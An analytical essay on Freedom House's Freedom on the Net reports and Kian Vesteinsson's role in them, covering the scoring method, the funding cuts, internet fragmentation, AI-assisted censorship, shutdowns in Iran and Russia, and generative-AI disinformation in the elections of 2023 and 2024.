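# Kian Vesteinsson on generative AI, censorship and repression in Freedom House reports

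## Who Kian Vesteinsson is and how Freedom on the Net is made

Kian Vesteinsson is deputy director for research at Freedom House, a Washington non-profit that has promoted democracy and human rights since 1941. He works on *Freedom on the Net*, its annual assessment of internet freedom, which covers how easily people in a country can get online, how heavily the authorities censor online content, and how well the law protects people's speech and privacy. Freedom House has published it every year since 2011, after a pilot in 2009. Since the 2023 edition, *Freedom on the Net* has discussed at length how governments use artificial intelligence to remove posts, spread fabricated text and images, and identify dissidents. Most of this writing is joint work and relies on country research by many other people, so the reliability of any one claim depends partly on who gathered the evidence and how.

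Vesteinsson worked on surveillance and privacy before joining Freedom House. According to his Freedom House staff biography, *Kian Vesteinsson*, he worked on police technology and national security surveillance at the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, a US professional body. He then became senior law and tech policy officer at Human Rights Watch, where he staffed the general counsel's office and contributed to research on surveillance in the United States. At Freedom House he covered Asia and sub-Saharan Africa for *Freedom on the Net*, and as senior research analyst he managed research for the whole project. Freedom House's *REPORT LAUNCH* (2026), the notice for the October 2026 launch event, gives his present title.

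Each edition combines a set of country assessments with a main essay on the global findings. Vesteinsson has contributed to every essay since 2022. The 2024 and 2025 bylines are listed in Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2024) and *Acknowledgements* (2025).

| Edition | Main essay | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | *Countering an Authoritarian Overhaul of the Internet* | Adrian Shahbaz, Allie Funk, Kian Vesteinsson |
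| 2023 | *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* | Allie Funk, Adrian Shahbaz, Kian Vesteinsson |
| 2024 | *The Struggle for Trust Online* | Allie Funk, Kian Vesteinsson, Grant Baker |
| 2025 | *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* | Kian Vesteinsson, Grant Baker |
| 2026 | *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* | Kian Vesteinsson |

The 2026 essay is the only one Vesteinsson wrote alone. Funk was research director for technology and democracy during the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions, and Shahbaz was vice president of research and analysis in 2023.

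### How a country gets its score

Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* lists the 21 questions used to score each country, with nearly 100 subquestions to guide the scorer. The maximum for each question ranges from three to six points, and more points mean more freedom. Five questions on obstacles to access (infrastructure, price, shutdowns, competition among providers, independence of regulators) are worth up to 25 points. Eight on limits on content, such as blocking, forced deletion, self-censorship and covert manipulation, are worth up to 35. Another eight on violations of user rights, from weak legal protections and arrests to surveillance, physical violence and hacking, are worth up to 40. The total is the country's internet freedom score, from 0 to 100. A country is rated Free if it scores 70 or more, Partly Free from 40 to 69, and Not Free below 40.

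The United States lost three points in the 2025 edition, falling from 76 to 73, and stayed at 73 in 2026. One reason for the fall was that the Trump administration had revoked the visas of some foreign nationals over nonviolent online expression and detained them for a month or two. Such detentions fit most naturally under the question on whether people face penalties for what they do online, which is worth six points. A government that jailed every critic it could find would therefore lose at most six points on that question, and any further loss would have to come from other questions, such as those on surveillance or self-censorship. The United States is still rated Free, but losing four more points would make it Partly Free.

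The bands make small changes look large. A country that scores 22 points for access, 25 for content and 23 for user rights would total 70 and be rated Free. If a scorer took away one point, perhaps for a new blocking order, the country would become Partly Free. Georgia moved from Free to Partly Free in 2026.

The checklist has no separate question about AI. In 2023, it named AI in one subquestion, about state surveillance without proper oversight, and another subquestion mentioned "advanced technology to automate censorship". Freedom House has since added generative AI systems to the services that a law might force to restrict material, and scorers now consider whether automated systems generate favoured narratives as well as amplify them. But covert manipulation of online information and the diversity and reliability of what people can read are each worth only four points. A country flooded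 with AI-generated propaganda could lose fewer points than the gap between Iran's 2026 score and almost any other country's. The scores are therefore a poor measure of what AI has done to a country, and the essays use a different kind of number for that.

### What "at least 16 countries" means

In Freedom House's *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson reported that tools able to generate images, text or audio had been used to distort information on political or social issues in at least 16 countries. Freedom House had gathered cases from all 70 countries in that edition. In Nigeria, an audio clip purported to catch an opposition candidate planning to rig the vote. In Pakistan, former prime minister Imran Khan shared an AI-generated video of a woman facing down riot police. One documented case is enough to put a country on such a list, so the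 total doesn't measure how often the tools were used. It also includes uses by people outside government, such as Khan, who was then in open conflict with Pakistan's military-backed establishment.

The figure measures how many countries the practice had spread to. It doesn't measure how often anyone did it, how many people saw the result, or whether it changed any voter's mind. The three authors thought 16 was probably too low, because many AI companies did not require labels on what their tools produced, and researchers and fact-checkers had trouble proving that an item was AI-generated. Better detection would raise the count from one year to the next even if the number of fakes stayed flat.

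Counts of laws have a similar weakness, because a law can qualify whether or not officials enforce it. The same essay found 22 countries whose laws require or encourage platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavoured speech. Percentages of internet users can also be misread. Freedom House estimated in 2023 that 78 percent of the world's internet users lived in countries where the authorities had arrested or imprisoned someone over a post. That figure describes where users live, and most of them had never dealt with the police over anything they wrote.

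"Record" counts can mislead when the number of countries changes. In 2023, people faced legal repercussions for online expression in a record 55 of 70 countries. The 2025 edition reported a new record for arrests and imprisonment, 57 of 72 countries. Freedom House had added Chile and the Netherlands in between, and both counts come to 79 percent of the countries covered.

### The loss of US funding

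Until 2025, people outside Freedom House did the first round of scoring. Staff invited at least one researcher or organisation per country, trained them in the method, and received draft scores with a full narrative report. The researchers then met by region to challenge and adjust one another's scores, and staff reviewed the whole set for consistency. More than 85 analysts and advisers took part in 2023. The 2024 edition covered 72 countries and had more than 95 independent researchers. Those for 25 of the countries, including China, Russia and Iran, asked to remain anonymous, which protects them but also means that outsiders can't judge their expertise.

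The US State Department's democracy and human rights bureau helped fund *Freedom on the Net* through a multiyear grant. The Trump administration froze foreign assistance in January 2025, and the grant ended on March 4. In *Authoritarians Are Ramping Up Online Censorship*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Vesteinsson listed the project among those harmed by the freeze and called for "a reimagining of the funding architecture" behind groups that resist online censorship.

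He gave a fuller account that November to Iyer and Hendrix (2025), in *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year*, an analysis for the news site Tech Policy Press. He told them that after the government money ended, Freedom House had to end its longstanding contracts with researchers and redesign the project. A mix of public and private sources paid for the 2025 edition, including foundations and individuals who had kept up or increased their giving. He said the edition would have been impossible without the outside researchers and experts who care about human rights online. He added that the organisation was still working out how to deliver the research each year.

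For 2025, Freedom House staff did the research and reviewed the scores for all 72 countries. They also wrote short summaries, which replaced the earlier country reports by outside specialists. Staff consulted independent experts on the scores for a majority of countries, and on the summaries for a smaller group. Freedom House thanked about twenty experts and organisations by name, plus anonymous ones from Bangladesh, Georgia, Kyrgyzstan and Russia.

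Freedom House reduced its coverage in 2026, pausing work on 34 countries and keeping 38, chosen to span different regions, types of regime and types of internet control (Vesteinsson, 2026, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*). Staff again wrote summaries for the country texts and consulted outside experts on only some of them (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026, *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*). At the report's launch, Vesteinsson said the 38 countries had about 71 percent of the world's internet users, compared with 88 percent for the countries covered in 2023 (Hendrix, 2026, *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet*).

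### Sixteen years of decline

Vesteinsson opens the 2026 essay by reporting that global internet freedom fell for the 16th consecutive year. The 2023 report was the 13th edition and announced the 13th decline, so every edition of the index has recorded a decline. The tallies for the 2024 and 2025 editions come from Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2024* (2024) and the Global Democracy Coalition's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025), a summary of that year's report.

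| Edition | Countries | Fell | Rose | Share that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 70 | 29 | 20 | 41% |
| 2024 | 72 | 27 | 18 | 38% |
| 2025 | 72 | 28 | 17 | 39% |
| 2026 | 38 | 16 | 8 | 42% |

The streak of declines probably holds despite the smaller sample. Each country is compared with its own earlier score, so removing one country doesn't affect another's result, and the share of countries in decline has barely changed. Declines outnumbered gains by eight in 2026. To reverse that across all 72 countries, the 34 paused countries would have needed at least nine more gains than declines, when all 72 produced only 17 gains in the previous edition. That would have been possible but very unusual. Still, nobody scored those 34 countries, and Freedom House did not choose the other 38 at random. The 2026 data therefore support only the conclusion that internet freedom declined, on balance,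 in 38 countries that hold most of the world's internet users.

The effect of the 2025 change of scorers is harder to judge. That year Freedom House compared its own staff's scores with earlier ones that outside researchers had drafted and regional meetings had reviewed, and a one-point difference counts as a rise or a fall. The change could bias the results in either direction. Staff in Washington might miss arrests in a provincial town that a local researcher would have heard about, and so record no change, or they might rely on international news, which covers crackdowns more than quiet reforms. The questions and coding guidelines did not change, and outside experts provided some check. Scoring a dozen countries by both methods would show how much the switch mattered.

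The cut affects other headline figures more. Hendrix and Jahangir reported that only 9.1 percent of the world's internet users live in countries rated Free in 2026, down from 17 percent in 2023. Over the same period, the share of users in countries that Freedom House did not assess rose from 12 percent to about 29 percent, so an unknown part of that drop is due to missing data. Estonia replaced Iceland, which had ranked as the freest online environment through 2025, but this change may also partly reflect which countries remained on the list.

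### Criticism of Freedom House's ratings

Scholars have argued for decades about Freedom House's scores, mostly those in *Freedom in the World*, its older survey of political rights and civil liberties. Gerardo Munck and Jay Verkuilen, in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Democracy* (2002), criticised how the survey measured its concepts and combined the results into a total. Nils Steiner compared its ratings with rival indices in *Comparing Freedom House Democracy Scores to Alternative Indices and Testing for Political Bias* (2016) and found signs that it had favoured US allies, more clearly before 1988 than afterwards. Andrew Little and Anne Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), found that objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, showed little global decline in democracy over the previous decade, and suggested that expert coders might have grown more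 pessimistic.

None of these is a test of *Freedom on the Net*, and some apply to it better than others. Munck and Verkuilen's complaint has less force here because Freedom House publishes its questions with their point ranges and offers the country data for download. Little and Meng's seems to me the most serious, at least for anyone who relies on the streak, because sixteen declines in sixteen editions could come from either a steadily worsening internet or steadily stricter scorers. Some of the evidence, such as Iran's blackout of about 88 days in 2026, is less open to this objection because establishing that a shutdown happened doesn't require an expert's judgment.

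The other criticism concerns funding. The State Department, Amazon, Google and Verizon supported the 2023 edition, while the report assesses the United States and its method takes the conduct of technology companies into account. Proton, which sells a virtual private network (VPN), a tool for getting round censorship, helped to fund the 2025 edition. Its VPN manager sat on the panel at the 2026 launch, where Freedom House urged governments to fund such tools.

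Freedom House has consistently given the same answer. In 2023 it stated that its donors have no say in what it studies, what it finds or which policies it recommends. The 2025 edition carried a similar assurance and noted that private US donations paid for all US-related work. The US score fell substantially over the years, including years when the US government provided part of the funding. That is decent evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that the State Department bought its own country a good score. It is much weaker evidence against Steiner's concern, which was about the scores of countries friendly to the US.

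## Isolated national networks and AI censorship in the 2022 and 2023 reports

Vesteinsson's first main essay for *Freedom on the Net* was about internet fragmentation, the division of the global internet into separate national segments, and had little to do with AI. Shahbaz, Funk and Vesteinsson (2022), in *Countering an Authoritarian Overhaul of the Internet*, traced fragmentation to restrictions on news and information, state control of the technical infrastructure, and limits on sending personal data across borders. A year later, the same three people wrote about censorship by AI. Censorship angers people and costs money, and both essays deal with this problem. A government can reduce it by making removals harder to notice, or by building a domestic substitute for whatever it cuts off.

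### How governments fragment the internet

The physical network was still intact in 2022, but authorities in 47 of the 70 countries had limited access to information sources abroad. Most did so to contain dissent, though the European Union had also told its members' telecoms companies to block the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. The degree of isolation therefore varied widely among the 47 countries. It was most extreme in Myanmar, where the military junta blocked all but an estimated 1,200 websites and platforms on mobile connections.

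Blocking a platform works better when its users have an alternative. After Russia blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter in 2022, users moved to VK and Odnoklassniki, whose parent company belongs partly to Kremlin allies. The Russian government already required phones to come with domestic apps installed, and it reportedly offered influencers monthly payments to leave YouTube and TikTok for Russian rivals and follow the official line. Shahbaz and colleagues argued that blocking foreign platforms does a government less harm at home if users move to state-aligned ones.

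At least 23 countries proposed or passed laws on where personal data may go. Some of these laws protect people, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets companies send personal data only to places with sufficient safeguards. Rwanda's law of October 2021 requires companies to store data inside the country unless the cybersecurity regulator permits otherwise. The authorities there had already placed agents inside telecoms companies for surveillance. The three authors used the term "data washing" for laws that resemble the European one but exempt the state or put a politicised regulator in charge.

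Control of infrastructure was the rarest method, attempted by at least seven governments. In China, foreign traffic enters through a few state-controlled chokepoints, where the authorities can filter, block and monitor it. Cambodia planned a single national gateway but postponed it in February 2022. In occupied Kherson, in southern Ukraine, Russian troops forced service providers to route their traffic through Russian networks, which cut residents off from the major social media platforms and many Ukrainian news sites. Few governments go this far, since isolation slows connections and hurts domestic businesses.

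Shahbaz and colleagues were more hopeful about internet shutdowns. Governments in 14 countries had cut or slowed service, down from 20 in the 2021 edition and 22 in 2020, and the remaining shutdowns seemed shorter and more local. The authors credited the improvement to lawsuits, research on the economic damage shutdowns cause, and campaigning before elections.

### State control of chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, midway through the next coverage period. In Freedom House's 2023 essay, Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson saw chatbots as a possible way around censorship. Developers train them on text from the global internet, so a chatbot might give people in closed countries information found on blocked websites.

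In February 2023, Chinese regulators ordered the technology companies Tencent and Ant Group to block access to ChatGPT through their services, including through other developers' apps in their app stores. Apple removed more than 100 similar apps from its Chinese store to comply with local rules. For Chinese products, such as Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, the government regulated the training data, requiring "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" as the Communist Party defines them. It also controlled who could enter the market. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, approved 41 suppliers of generative AI in June 2023, and companies released five chatbots to the public that August.

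Chinese companies' chatbots refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square crackdown and repeated party claims about Taiwan. The repeated claims are arguably worse for users, because someone who gets a refusal at least learns that the topic is forbidden, while a fluent answer built on censored text looks like any other answer. Early research cited in the essay indicated that chatbots reproduce the censorship in their training data, so a government could shape answers without listing every banned question.

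The report gave little evidence from outside China. Vietnamese officials told citizens not to use ChatGPT, saying it "distorts" and smears the state and the ruling party, but the warning did not block access. Russian companies, including Yandex, had launched their own chatbots, but the report gave no examples of those chatbots censoring anything. It predicted that a growing number of governments would make chatbots serve existing censorship, based on how states had earlier brought social media under control.

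Chinese supervision has since become more detailed, and officials inspect a system's settings as well as its output. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, in the *Journal of Democracy*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) describe a national registry, dating from March 2022, in which major platforms must file key details of their recommendation algorithms and update the filing when the system changes. Later rules on generative AI added identity checks for users and human review of politically sensitive functions, and a major update can trigger a security review.

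### Ordering platforms to automate removal

The other half of the 2023 argument concerned social media, and its strongest example was India. In early 2023 the Indian government ordered YouTube and Twitter to restrict access within the country to a BBC documentary about communal violence in Gujarat that took place while Narendra Modi, now prime minister, led the state. Vesteinsson explained the legal basis that October in *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool of Repression*, an interview with Hendrix (2023). He said that India's IT Rules, which regulate online platforms, let officials order removals under "emergency measures", and that the government had begun to use those powers against criticism of itself.

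According to the essay, the order also meant that YouTube and Twitter had to scan for other posts sharing the documentary, because the IT Rules require large platforms to run automated tools that look for content officials have previously ordered removed. If a student uploaded a clip a month later, the platform's software would have to find it, without an official seeing the clip or writing another order. One government decision could therefore lead to thousands of removals, although the essay has no figure for how many posts the scanning caught. Students in Kolkata still screened the film in person.

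Vietnamese regulations passed in August 2022 let the Ministry of Public Security block any platform that fails to remove "toxic" content within one day of notice. The authors argued that companies could meet this deadline only through automation, and that the threat of blocking would push them to delete too much. Vietnamese authorities later explicitly demanded that companies use AI. Nigeria's code of practice of October 2022 gives companies 48 hours after a government agency notifies them. It was unclear whether anyone had enforced the code since President Bola Tinubu's election in February 2023.

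These laws help to explain the essay's count of at least 22 countries with such requirements. (The figure is 21 in the key findings on the web page, but 22 in the body of the essay and the PDF.) The total includes countries that require automation only indirectly, through tight deadlines. But a deadline that starts when an official flags a post doesn't obviously require AI, because the official has already found the post and a moderator can delete it in minutes. Automation becomes necessary when the law makes the company search for banned material itself, as India's does, or when notices arrive faster than staff can read them. A 48-hour limit in a country that sends few notices is therefore weak evidence of automated censorship, though a much shorter limit, such as the three hours India introduced in 2026, is stronger evidence.

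So the figure of 22 is best read as a count of countries whose laws create some pressure to automate moderation. It is also hard to tell what the laws changed, because the big platforms already used automated moderation everywhere to enforce their own rules. Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson accepted that automation helps to detect influence operations and spares human moderators from viewing child abuse and graphic violence. But they objected to governments directing the same tools at political and religious speech, and warned that the tools make more mistakes with slang and with languages other than English.

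Vesteinsson and his two co-authors used the digital dictator's dilemma to explain why a government might prefer automated removal to blocking a site. In this dilemma, an undemocratic leader must weigh the benefits of online control against the public anger it causes. When Nigeria blocked Twitter for seven months, after the company deleted a post in which President Muhammadu Buhari appeared to threaten separatists with violence, every Nigerian user could see what the government had done. When software deletes one post, often only its author notices, and the author may blame the company. The three wrote that automation "may ease" the dilemma, and the hedge is appropriate because they had no evidence on how angry people were under either method.

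### AI surveillance in the 2023 essay

Surveillance gets much less space. The introduction mentions systems that trawl social media for signs of dissent and datasets that, paired with facial scans, help identify and track pro-democracy protesters. A graphic in the Freedom House PDF lists the likely harms. One is that social media monitoring treats everyone as a possible wrongdoer, abandoning standards such as probable cause, the US requirement that police have grounds for suspicion before a search or arrest.

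The 2023 essay doesn't count the countries that use AI for surveillance, and it has no detailed example comparable to the BBC documentary. Its fullest account of authorities finding dissidents online is from Myanmar, where the army and its informants shared information about dissidents in Telegram groups, and that account doesn't mention AI. Funk told Hendrix that AI had worsened repression for years, "especially as it relates to surveillance", but that the report had not focused on this. The essay is therefore a poor source for claims about how widely governments use AI to watch people.

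### Shutdowns and approved lists, from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Freedom House found that 41 of 70 governments had blocked websites with political, social or religious content, a record and one more than the year before. At least 16 countries restricted connectivity, up from 14. These increases suggest that automated removal had not greatly eased the dilemma, because governments that could use it should otherwise have needed fewer blocks and shutdowns.

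The 2023 report acknowledges that governments still use older methods of repression, and treats this as a limit on what AI can do. Automated filters struggle when a crisis produces a flood of unfamiliar posts. In the interview, Vesteinsson described the protests that followed a deadly fire in the Chinese region of Xinjiang in November 2022. People used coded references, and at first the censors were "not able to respond to the scale of the content", though they later caught up. He also gave a more practical reason why older methods survive, which is that it is "a lot easier to lock up protestors" than to tell platforms how to adjust their algorithms during a crisis. As an example from India, he cited the state of Manipur, which had just ended an internet shutdown of about 150 days.

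Iran was a far larger case in 2026. In January, the authorities enforced a 20-day blackout during nationwide protests in which thousands died, according to the Australian broadcaster SBS (2026). After the United States and Israel attacked on February 28, access to the global internet fell to roughly 1 percent of its pre-war level. Most Iranians stayed cut off for 88 days, the longest nationwide shutdown *Freedom on the Net* has recorded. At the launch of the 2026 report, Vesteinsson said such shutdowns leave people unable to find life-saving medical information or check on their families (Hendrix). The Persian-language broadcaster Radio Farda (2026) reported that Iran's score fell from 13 to 9.

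Filterwatch's *Wartime Digital Isolation* (2026), an analysis by several groups that monitor internet traffic, found that Iran's National Information Network stayed up while the state dismantled global connections and moved towards whitelisting, which blocks everything except approved services and users. Shahbaz and colleagues had described the same network in 2022, when a proposed law would have put Iran's internet gateways under a group that included the military and intelligence agencies. By May 2026, people with "White SIM cards" or a government service called "Internet Pro" could reach foreign websites with little trouble, according to Filterwatch's *Network monitoring May 2026 new hybrid model of internet shutdowns in Iran* (2026).

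Whitelisting doesn't need AI, because it blocks everything that nobody has approved instead of judging which of millions of posts are dangerous. It is expensive, however. A member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce estimated direct losses at $30 million to $40 million a day, with indirect losses perhaps twice as high (OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026)). If that rate held for all 88 days, the direct losses alone came to between $2.6 billion and $3.5 billion. The Iranian government also faced criticism at home, and Filterwatch reported that state institutions fought over whether to restore access. The domestic network and the special SIM cards reduced the cost of isolation for the state and the people it favoured, but everyone else still bore most of it.

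Russia has been building something similar. It now has a list of state-backed sites that stay online during shutdowns, including Max, a messaging app that Vesteinsson's 2026 essay describes as loaded with surveillance features. Vesteinsson also reported that President Vladimir Putin had consolidated control over internet service providers to keep approved sites available. FREE Network's *Towards a Russian Internet?* (2026) used three independent sets of measurements and found a sharp rise since 2022 in disruptions, blocked platforms and censored websites. It attributed the rise to a long shift from fairly decentralised regulation to central infrastructure that can filter traffic at scale. Max closely fits the 2022 essay's argument that people who already use a state-friendly domestic app have less reason to protest when the foreign one disappears.

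Its optimism about shutdowns has fared worse. The digital rights group Access Now and its partners counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most they have recorded (Scoop's *Rising And Resisting In The Darkness* (2026)). Myanmar had 95 and India 65, together just over half the total, while Russia had 19 and Iran 11 (Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025 Annual Report* (2026)). These numbers aren't comparable with Freedom House's 14 countries, because Access Now counts separate shutdowns and includes countries outside the index. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that governments were giving up shutdowns.

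### How much AI helps a censor

Steve Feldstein, whose research the 2023 essay lists among its influences, still thinks AI is very important. In *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, an introduction to ten essays for the Carnegie Endowment, Feldstein and Joshi (2026) argue that AI gives authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency. In 2021 a few repressive states used it, China most of all. Advanced models have since become much cheaper to run, and governments with fewer resources can now afford to search messages, bank records and drone footage. This supports the 2023 forecast that this use of AI would spread.

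Feldstein and Joshi's numbers support it less well. The average score on their measure of digital repression rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025, and they call AI "undoubtedly" a big factor. But the measure also covers internet shutdowns, which don't require AI, and repression rising as AI spread doesn't show that one caused the other. They also point to activists who have used digital tools to expose corruption, as in Hungary, where this helped unseat a powerful incumbent. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, likewise reject the assumption that AI simply favours autocracies.

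Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that prediction has a weakness that better engineering can't remove, which they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Any system that estimates risk needs a threshold above which it treats a person or a message as dangerous. If the threshold is low, the system catches more real opponents but also more harmless people, who may then turn against the government. If it is high, the system misses real opponents.

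When real threats are rare, a government filter can't easily catch most of them without also removing many harmless posts. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 of a million posts call for protest, and that a filter catches 95 percent of them while wrongly flagging 2 percent of the rest. It would remove 950 protest posts and 19,980 harmless ones, so about 95 percent of its removals would be mistakes. Raising the threshold until the filter wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of harmless posts would cut the mistakes to 999, but if the stricter filter caught only 60 percent of the protest posts, 400 would stay up.

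This constraint is real, but it probably limits the police more than the censor. Wrongly arresting 19,980 people would cause an uproar, while wrongly deleting 19,980 posts might cause some grumbling about a platform's bad software, which is what Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson feared. The article's main Chinese example is also weaker than its theory. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe "threshold whiplash", a cycle of tightening and sudden loosening, and illustrate it with the end of China's zero-COVID policy in December 2022, after protesters had held up blank sheets of paper. Those protests were against lockdowns that local officials had enforced for nearly three years. They show that over-enforcement provokes people, but give little evidence about whether an AI system had set its threshold too low.

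In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Journal of Democracy, October 2026), Lian adds that surveillance can find an opponent, but regimes still need people to carry out coercion, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. Control of the network reduces that risk because far fewer people have to obey. To make sure even those few would obey, Myanmar's junta forced the Norwegian company Telenor to sell its operations to a military-aligned firm, and in September 2022 officials forced the sale of the last provider with any independence.

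## AI disinformation, from the 2023 warning to the 2024 elections

Besides blocking content and automating its removal, governments spread their own, and many did so before generative AI was available. In Freedom House's 2023 essay, Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson reported that at least 47 of 70 governments had used progovernment commentators to covertly steer online discussion, twice as many governments as a decade earlier. Some commentators work directly for the state. Myanmar's military, for example, ordered thousands of soldiers to praise the junta and harass its critics on social media.

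Others are contractors. A ministry or campaign that hires a public relations firm or an influencer can deny involvement, and investigators have more trouble tracing the operation to its source. Clients are sometimes identified anyway. Meta linked an Israeli company, Mind Force, to accounts that supported Angola's ruling party, and then one of the company's employees publicly disclosed that the Angolan government was a client.

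Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson argued that generative AI would make it much cheaper to produce what these networks post. In Kyrgyzstan, political parties had hired bloggers and high schoolers to post propaganda, and one group reportedly paid $350,000 for an AI-generated bot network that created 150 fake profiles a day. An Israeli firm known as Team Jorge reportedly had a platform that turned keywords into text and used fake accounts to promote it. Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson expected commentators and firms to "undoubtedly increase their reliance" on such tools, and to fill the internet with so many fabrications that reliable sources would be harder to find.

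This argument depends on the networks already having an audience. Cheap text is of little use to someone without readers, but a government with soldiers' accounts, friendly media and paid influencers can distribute as much as it can produce. Such a government was already getting its message out, though, so AI might save it little more than wages. The authors did not estimate how much cheaper a campaign would become or how many more people it would reach.

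They were also cautious about timing. They listed AI cases in 16 countries, far fewer than the 47 with commentators. Governments and their contractors need time to adopt new technology, and they thought the early dominance of English-language tools might slow its spread. They still considered 16 an undercount, and added that it can be hard to trace AI-made content to its creator.

### Who was behind the 2023 cases

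The clearest government case was Venezuela, where state media outlets in early 2023 distributed videos of news anchors from an international English-language channel that did not exist. The anchors were avatars from Synthesia, a company that uses machine learning and footage of paid actors to make videos for clients. The research firm Graphika also linked Synthesia to Wolf News, another invented station, which promoted the Chinese Communist Party's views to Americans. The Wolf News videos were poor quality and reached few people.

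Freedom House did not say who made the Nigerian audio clip about vote rigging. The clip would have helped the opposition candidate's rivals, but that doesn't show that any of them made it.

Gizmodo's *Generative AI Is the Newest Tool in the Dictator's Handbook* (2023) reports that Imran Khan's video showed supporters chanting his name, then a still image of a woman and riot police. Khan wanted to show that Pakistan's women were on his side. He was out of power by then, so the video was not a case of government repression.

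In April 2023, someone leaked audio clips of Palanivel Thiagarajan, a prominent official in the ruling party of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, disparaging his colleagues. He said the clips were machine-generated, but independent researchers found that at least one was authentic. *Freedom on the Net 2023* uses the case to illustrate the liar's dividend, the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake when people know that fakes are common.

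The problem can also affect fact-checkers. After a ruling-party member was killed in Ethiopia's Amhara region, state-affiliated media released audio that supposedly linked a militia to the killing. An organisation published a report alleging that someone had manipulated the recordings with AI, and a fact-checking group then accused the organisation of being fake.

So only one of the four cases was plainly a government campaign, which makes the 16-country count weak evidence about repression.

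Some of the harm doesn't depend on fooling voters. Most nonconsensual sexual deepfakes target women, often to damage their reputations and drive them out of public life. In 2018, an online campaign used manipulated pornographic videos against Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist and critic of the government. Such a video can humiliate its target even if every viewer knows it is fake, and studies of election results won't measure that harm.

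### Censorship and manipulation in the 2024 report

The next edition, *The Struggle for Trust Online* (Funk, Vesteinsson and Baker, 2024), examined the warning during an unusually busy election year. It reported that 41 of the 72 countries it covered held or prepared for nationwide elections between June 2023 and May 2024. Governments in at least 25 of the 41 blocked websites, restricted social media or cut internet access. Progovernment commentators were active in at least 21.

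The Record's *More than two dozen countries have used internet outages to sway elections* (2024) treats the figure of 25 in its headline as a count of shutdowns, but blocking websites was the most common method and shutdowns were the rarest. The 2024 figure of 21 of 41 covers only countries with elections, so it does not show a fall from 47 of 70.

Funk and colleagues considered manipulation a safer tactic for governments than open censorship because it is less visible and may provoke less anger. This resembles the previous year's argument about automated removal. Much of the manipulation involved no advanced technology. In Taiwan, fashion and makeup influencers posted false claims of vote rigging that matched a campaign originating in China. Azerbaijan's government gave foreign content creators free travel and accommodation in Baku, and they praised the integrity of an election that the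 government had heavily manipulated.

### Campaign uses and deceptive uses of AI

Many of the uses of AI described in the 2024 report were ordinary or nearly ordinary campaigning. Prabowo Subianto, who won Indonesia's presidency, used an AI-generated avatar to present himself as a cuddly cat lover, which drew attention away from credible allegations that he had committed human rights abuses as a military commander. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a US advocacy group, reported that candidates in Indonesia also paid for a service that wrote speeches with ChatGPT. In Argentina, Sergio Massa's camp mocked an earlier remark by his opponent, Javier Milei, by posting a manipulated video of Milei describing a private market for human organs.

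Opposition movements used AI to get around repression. Khan was in prison during Pakistan's February 2024 election, so his party held virtual rallies where an AI avatar delivered speeches he had written in his cell. Users reported trouble getting online during the rallies, and the authorities restricted mobile service on election day and later blocked X. In Belarus, the opposition created an AI-generated candidate, Yas Gaspadar, who could talk to voters without risking arrest.

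The report's main example of deception by a government's supporters came from Rwanda, where a network of accounts spread AI-generated messages and images praising President Paul Kagame before the July 2024 election. Some of the accounts accidentally posted the instructions used to generate the propaganda, according to a July 2024 article on the news site allAfrica. The network flooded real discussions with unrelated or pro-government posts and tried to discredit reporters working on the Rwanda Classified investigation. A reader following an election hashtag would probably have seen what looked like uncritical support for Kagame.

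Chatbots from major technology companies also gave voters wrong information about registration and postal voting. This was harmful, but it was caused by unreliable software rather than an intent to deceive.

Funk and colleagues concluded that generative AI did not yet seem to have made influence operations much more effective. The available evidence suggested a minimal effect on election outcomes. OpenAI said it had stopped people with links to China, Iran, Israel and Russia from using ChatGPT in several influence campaigns, which had attracted little engagement. The European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-founded research network, found generative AI in only about 4 percent of the false and misleading narratives it detected in June 2024.

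The conclusion is reasonable but less secure than it looks. In 2023, AI content was hard to detect, which was a reason to think the count of countries was too low. The same difficulty also makes it harder to show an effect, and by 2024 detection had become harder in some respects. X had banned nearly all scraping of its site, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow posts on Facebook and Instagram. The three authors acknowledged a "major research gap". Their evidence is good enough to rule out a wave of AI fakes that visibly swung elections, but it would not include a bot network that posted fluent text and was never caught.

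### Four tests for protecting election information

More than half of the 41 governments also tried to make election information more reliable. Funk and colleagues judged these efforts by four criteria:

- openness about how officials make decisions
- meaningful involvement of local civil society
- independent implementation with democratic oversight
- respect for international human rights standards

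South Africa did well on all four. Anyone could report a post to Real411, a portal run by the electoral commission and the group Media Monitoring Africa. Media, legal and technology experts then checked whether the post met a narrow definition of, for example, false information or incitement. If it did, the commission could refer it to the Electoral Court, to the platform or to journalists who might debunk it. No single official could order a post deleted for being embarrassing. Other favourable examples were Taiwan's Cofacts, where volunteers and professionals check claims that the public submits, and the EU's transparency requirements for large platforms.

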